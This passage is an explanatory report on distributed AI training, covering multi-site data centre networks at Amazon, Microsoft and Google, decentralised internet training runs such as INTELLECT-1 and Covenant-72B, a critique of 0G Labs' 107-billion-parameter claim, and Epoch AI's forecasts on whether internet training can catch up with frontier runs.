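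Connecting more sites might bring in a lot of power. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Norris and colleagues, who found that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres that agreed to cut their use for 22 hours a year. Such sites would be scattered across the country.

### Connected sites and confirmed runs

Companies have announced several networks of data centres, but a connection between two sites doesn't mean that a single model has trained on both.

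*AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes Amazon's Project Rainier, which had a million of the company's Trainium 2 chips in October 2025. An unnamed source told Albergotti the chips were spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of them answered users' requests. Anthropic used some for training in the evenings and paused those runs during the day, when demand rose. The article doesn't describe any run that used more than one site.

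Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network between its Fairwater data centres in those two places, which GeekWire puts roughly 700 miles apart. The company has deployed 120,000 miles of fibre for the network, some of it newly built, and plans to connect more sites. It says it chose a second location so far away because land and power are in short supply.

Distance alone shouldn't prevent a synchronous run between them. If the cable followed the shortest route, a signal would take about 6 milliseconds each way, while a Llama 3 training step took about six seconds.

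Microsoft describes the sites as working together on one job, but it doesn't name a finished model that used both. *Infinite scale* (2025) also says that training now includes pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production, and that the network lets Microsoft run each of these jobs wherever it has free GPUs. The connection would therefore be useful even if no single job ever ran at both sites.

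Google has announced the largest chip counts. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure*, say that the company can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. Google's new network, Virgo, connects chips only within a data centre. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*, say that Virgo can carry up to 47 petabits per second between the two halves of the 134,000-chip data centre, and that traffic between sites uses an older network called Jupiter. Neither announcement gives Jupiter's capacity between sites or names a model that trained on a million chips.

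Chips can also sit idle waiting for data even when the network's rated speed is high. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports a presentation by Ohio State University researchers, who listed congestion and lost data among the problems that slow long-distance training. They also stressed that software has to coordinate the chips, so a high transfer rate doesn't make two clusters work as one.

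| System | Locations | Has the company confirmed one run across them? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Rainier | Three states | No |
| Microsoft's Fairwater | Wisconsin and Atlanta | No finished model named |
| Google's newest TPUs | Several sites, over a million chips | No, only the capacity |
| Google's TPU v4 | Several data centres | Yes, Gemini Ultra in 2023 |
| Google's TPU v5p | Several data centres | Yes, Gemini 2.5 in 2025 |
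| Nvidia test | Two data centres, 1,000 km apart | A test with a 340-billion-parameter model |

DeepMind's 12-billion-parameter run with eight learners in four regions also crossed long distances, but it was an experiment with a small model.

Google's two Gemini runs are the best evidence that synchronous training works across several data centres. For Gemini Ultra, Google split the model within large groups of TPUs and used data parallelism between groups. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google's network had low enough latency and high enough bandwidth for ordinary synchronous training. Two years later, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Google had already trained across data centres, though perhaps not across regions.

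*Gemini 2.5* (2025), by Google's Gemini Team, reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the run's time computing. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or steps that engineers undid while debugging, so roughly 89% of the time went into useful steps. After a hardware failure, this elastic run lost tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, then continued at about 97% of its normal speed until the missing part returned.

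Hardware failures interrupted Gemini 2.5's training run several times an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Google used between 18,000 and 180,000 chips. If each chip failed once a year, as the Decoupled DiLoCo simulations assume, 18,000 chips would have about two failures an hour. At the much lower failure rate of Llama 3's training run, 180,000 chips would have three or four. The reported interruptions are therefore consistent with either failure rate and don't show how much developers would gain from independent learners.

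The data centres may also have been close together. Epoch AI suspects that Google used two to four nearby buildings, perhaps all on one campus, with a total power of 20 to 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is to count buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre. New Carlisle alone has at least five times as much power as Gemini 2.5 is likely to have needed. The confirmed runs show that a synchronous run can span buildings efficiently, but no company has confirmed a frontier run so large that it had to use distant sites to get enough power.

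Developers may not need such a run for some time. Epoch AI expects that much of a 10-gigawatt cluster's compute would go into synthetic data and rollouts for reinforcement learning, which distant sites can produce without exchanging gradients.

### Models trained over the internet

Small sites on the ordinary internet have far slower connections. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange of DeepSeek v3's gradients would take about eight days, and Epoch AI calculates that the whole run would take 5,000 years. Every project that trains over the internet therefore has to avoid most of this traffic. INTELLECT-1 exchanged compressed weight changes every 100 steps, and Covenant-72B did so every 30. Nous Research trained Consilience with an optimiser that sends heavily compressed updates at each step. Pluralis Research split the layers of its models among the participants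 and compressed the activations passed between them.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models against three that companies and researchers had trained in ordinary clusters. The last column gives each of the six models' average score on seven multiple-choice tests, with no examples provided. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP (6ND) | Participants | Average |
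|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | Approved; up to 14 servers at once | 57.7 |
| Pluralis, Protocol Model | 8 billion | – | – | – | – |
| Pluralis, volunteer network | 7.5 billion | – | – | Volunteers | – |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open to anyone; at least 70 in total | 69.6 |
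| LLaMA-2-7B (ordinary cluster) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | – | 61.3 |
| K2 (ordinary cluster) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | – | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B (ordinary cluster) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | – | 71.3 |

Epoch AI groups the larger Pluralis model with INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, in a range from 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

INTELLECT-1 came fairly close to LLaMA-2-7B with about 70% of the compute. Consilience did much worse than LLaMA-2-7B despite using more than three times as much compute. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, which is about what guessing would give. Lidin and colleagues used a checkpoint from a project still under way, so the result may not reflect what the method can achieve.

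Covenant-72B matched K2 with 13% less compute. But it trained on newer, carefully filtered web text and finished with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, about a quarter of which was instructions. These differences in data could easily hide a compute penalty of 20 or 30%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for data or training methods. After further training on conversations, Covenant-72B had mixed results against K2. It solved 26.3% of a set of competition mathematics problems to K2's 19.1%, but only 63.9% of a set of school mathematics problems to K2's 79.0%.

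Home computers could not have joined this run, because every replica held the whole model and each participant therefore needed at least eight B200s, which are powerful data centre GPUs. At most 20 participants could contribute to each exchange, and on average 16.9 did. If each had eight GPUs, about 135 GPUs were contributing on average.

With so few replicas, the network slowed the run very little. The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging their changes, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, which trained a model one seventh the size, the figure was about 82%. Covenant AI, the company behind the run, reduced the traffic by a factor of more than 146 and assumed that each participant could download at 500 megabits per second and upload at 110.

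Because anyone could join, the run needed protection against people who wanted rewards without doing the work. A validator measured whether a participant's changes lowered the loss on a few batches of text. If the changes helped more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, the validator gave a negative score, because the participant had probably copied someone else's changes. The validator also rescaled all contributions to a similar size so that no single participant could dominate the average.

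Adding thousands of such participants would exceed the limit on useful batch size. Each one processed about 393,000 tokens per step, so 17 of them processed 6.7 million. For a run on 1.1 trillion tokens, the 20% threshold is about 7 million tokens by the formula from Bergsma and colleagues, and the doubling point is 35 million, which 90 participants would reach. DiLoCo-style training works with somewhat larger batches, but not with batches hundreds of times larger. Each participant could process less text per step, but would then have to synchronise more often or leave its chips less busy. Pluralis's approach partly avoids this problem because many participants together hold one copy of the model.

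### The 107-billion-parameter claim

The company 0G Labs disputes that Covenant-72B was the largest model trained this way. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model eight months earlier, in July 2025, over ordinary 1-gigabit-per-second connections.

The experiment behind this claim was much smaller than a full training run. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained the model for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They used 160 GPUs and limited the connection speed between them in software to imitate a slow network. The loss reached 4.20, compared with 3.90 for a run that exchanged all its gradients at every step. This difference makes perplexity 35% higher, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. They report no benchmark results.

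The system processed 3,728 tokens per second. At that speed, processing the 1.1 trillion tokens used to train Covenant-72B would take more than nine years. The reported 357-fold speed-up is relative to ordinary gradient exchange over the same slow connections, a method no developer would use to train a large model because it processed only 10.4 tokens per second.

The experiment showed that the software could handle a model of this size. But it didn't produce a usable language model or involve sites on the real internet, so it belongs with tests of methods rather than the runs in the table. In March 2026, 0G Labs announced that it had begun retraining the model publicly and would release the weights.

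### Can internet runs catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. These runs still used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest ordinary runs, which was growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI estimated five and a half years, or 2031.

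Epoch AI thinks the methods could probably work at the scale of frontier models, but doubts that the projects could gather enough chips. It uses two earlier networks to estimate how many they might attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A 100-day run at that speed would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the leading models of 2023 and 2024. The equipment that secures Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI site, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The world has much more idle AI hardware than that, but its owners would need a reason to lend it.

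From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000 and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. These conclusions are inconsistent, because at 20-fold growth a year, a factor of 50 takes 1.3 years and a factor of 5,000 takes 2.8. Frontier runs would grow by a factor of 8 to 100 in that time, so the gap would shrink from a factor of 1,000 to between 20 and 160, then start to widen again. Epoch AI's forecast that internet training won't catch up this decade therefore looks more likely to be right than its reasoning suggests.

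Growth also seems to have slowed. The compute of the largest completed run increased eightfold from INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, or about fivefold a year. That is no faster than growth at the frontier, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

The gap in hardware may be larger than Epoch AI's figures imply. Epoch AI puts the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. But the batch sizes and exchange times in the paper by Lidin and colleagues give a speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which would make the network more than 4,000 times slower. The lower figure also better fits the number of GPUs that took part.

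Many proposals for monitoring AI development assume that frontier training happens at large sites that governments can easily find, as Epoch AI points out.

The developers of these networks are more optimistic. Lidin and colleagues argue that training over the internet can combine cheaper hardware from many owners and let people outside the largest companies help build large models. They hope open participation will become the normal way to train them. Payment could attract owners who wouldn't volunteer, which partly addresses Epoch AI's concern about the supply of chips. Covenant-72B had an average of 24.4 active participants per round for at most 20 places, so the rewards did attract more people than the run could use at once.

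But on average, only 16.9 of them passed the checks and contributed each round, and Covenant AI had to extend its training schedule because participation was lower than planned. If recruiting 20 servers was difficult, recruiting thousands would be much harder.

The optimism also comes from companies with a financial interest in it. Most of the paper's researchers work for Covenant AI, which coordinates contributors and their rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor. 0G Labs sells its own blockchain for AI agents, has raised money from cryptocurrency investors, and has a publicly traded token. Both companies benefit if more people believe such networks can compete with large data centres.

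Epoch AI expects frontier companies to keep building data centres, because they can afford them and use chips more efficiently there. It thinks training over the internet could still be used to produce larger open models, which can be useful without matching the frontier.
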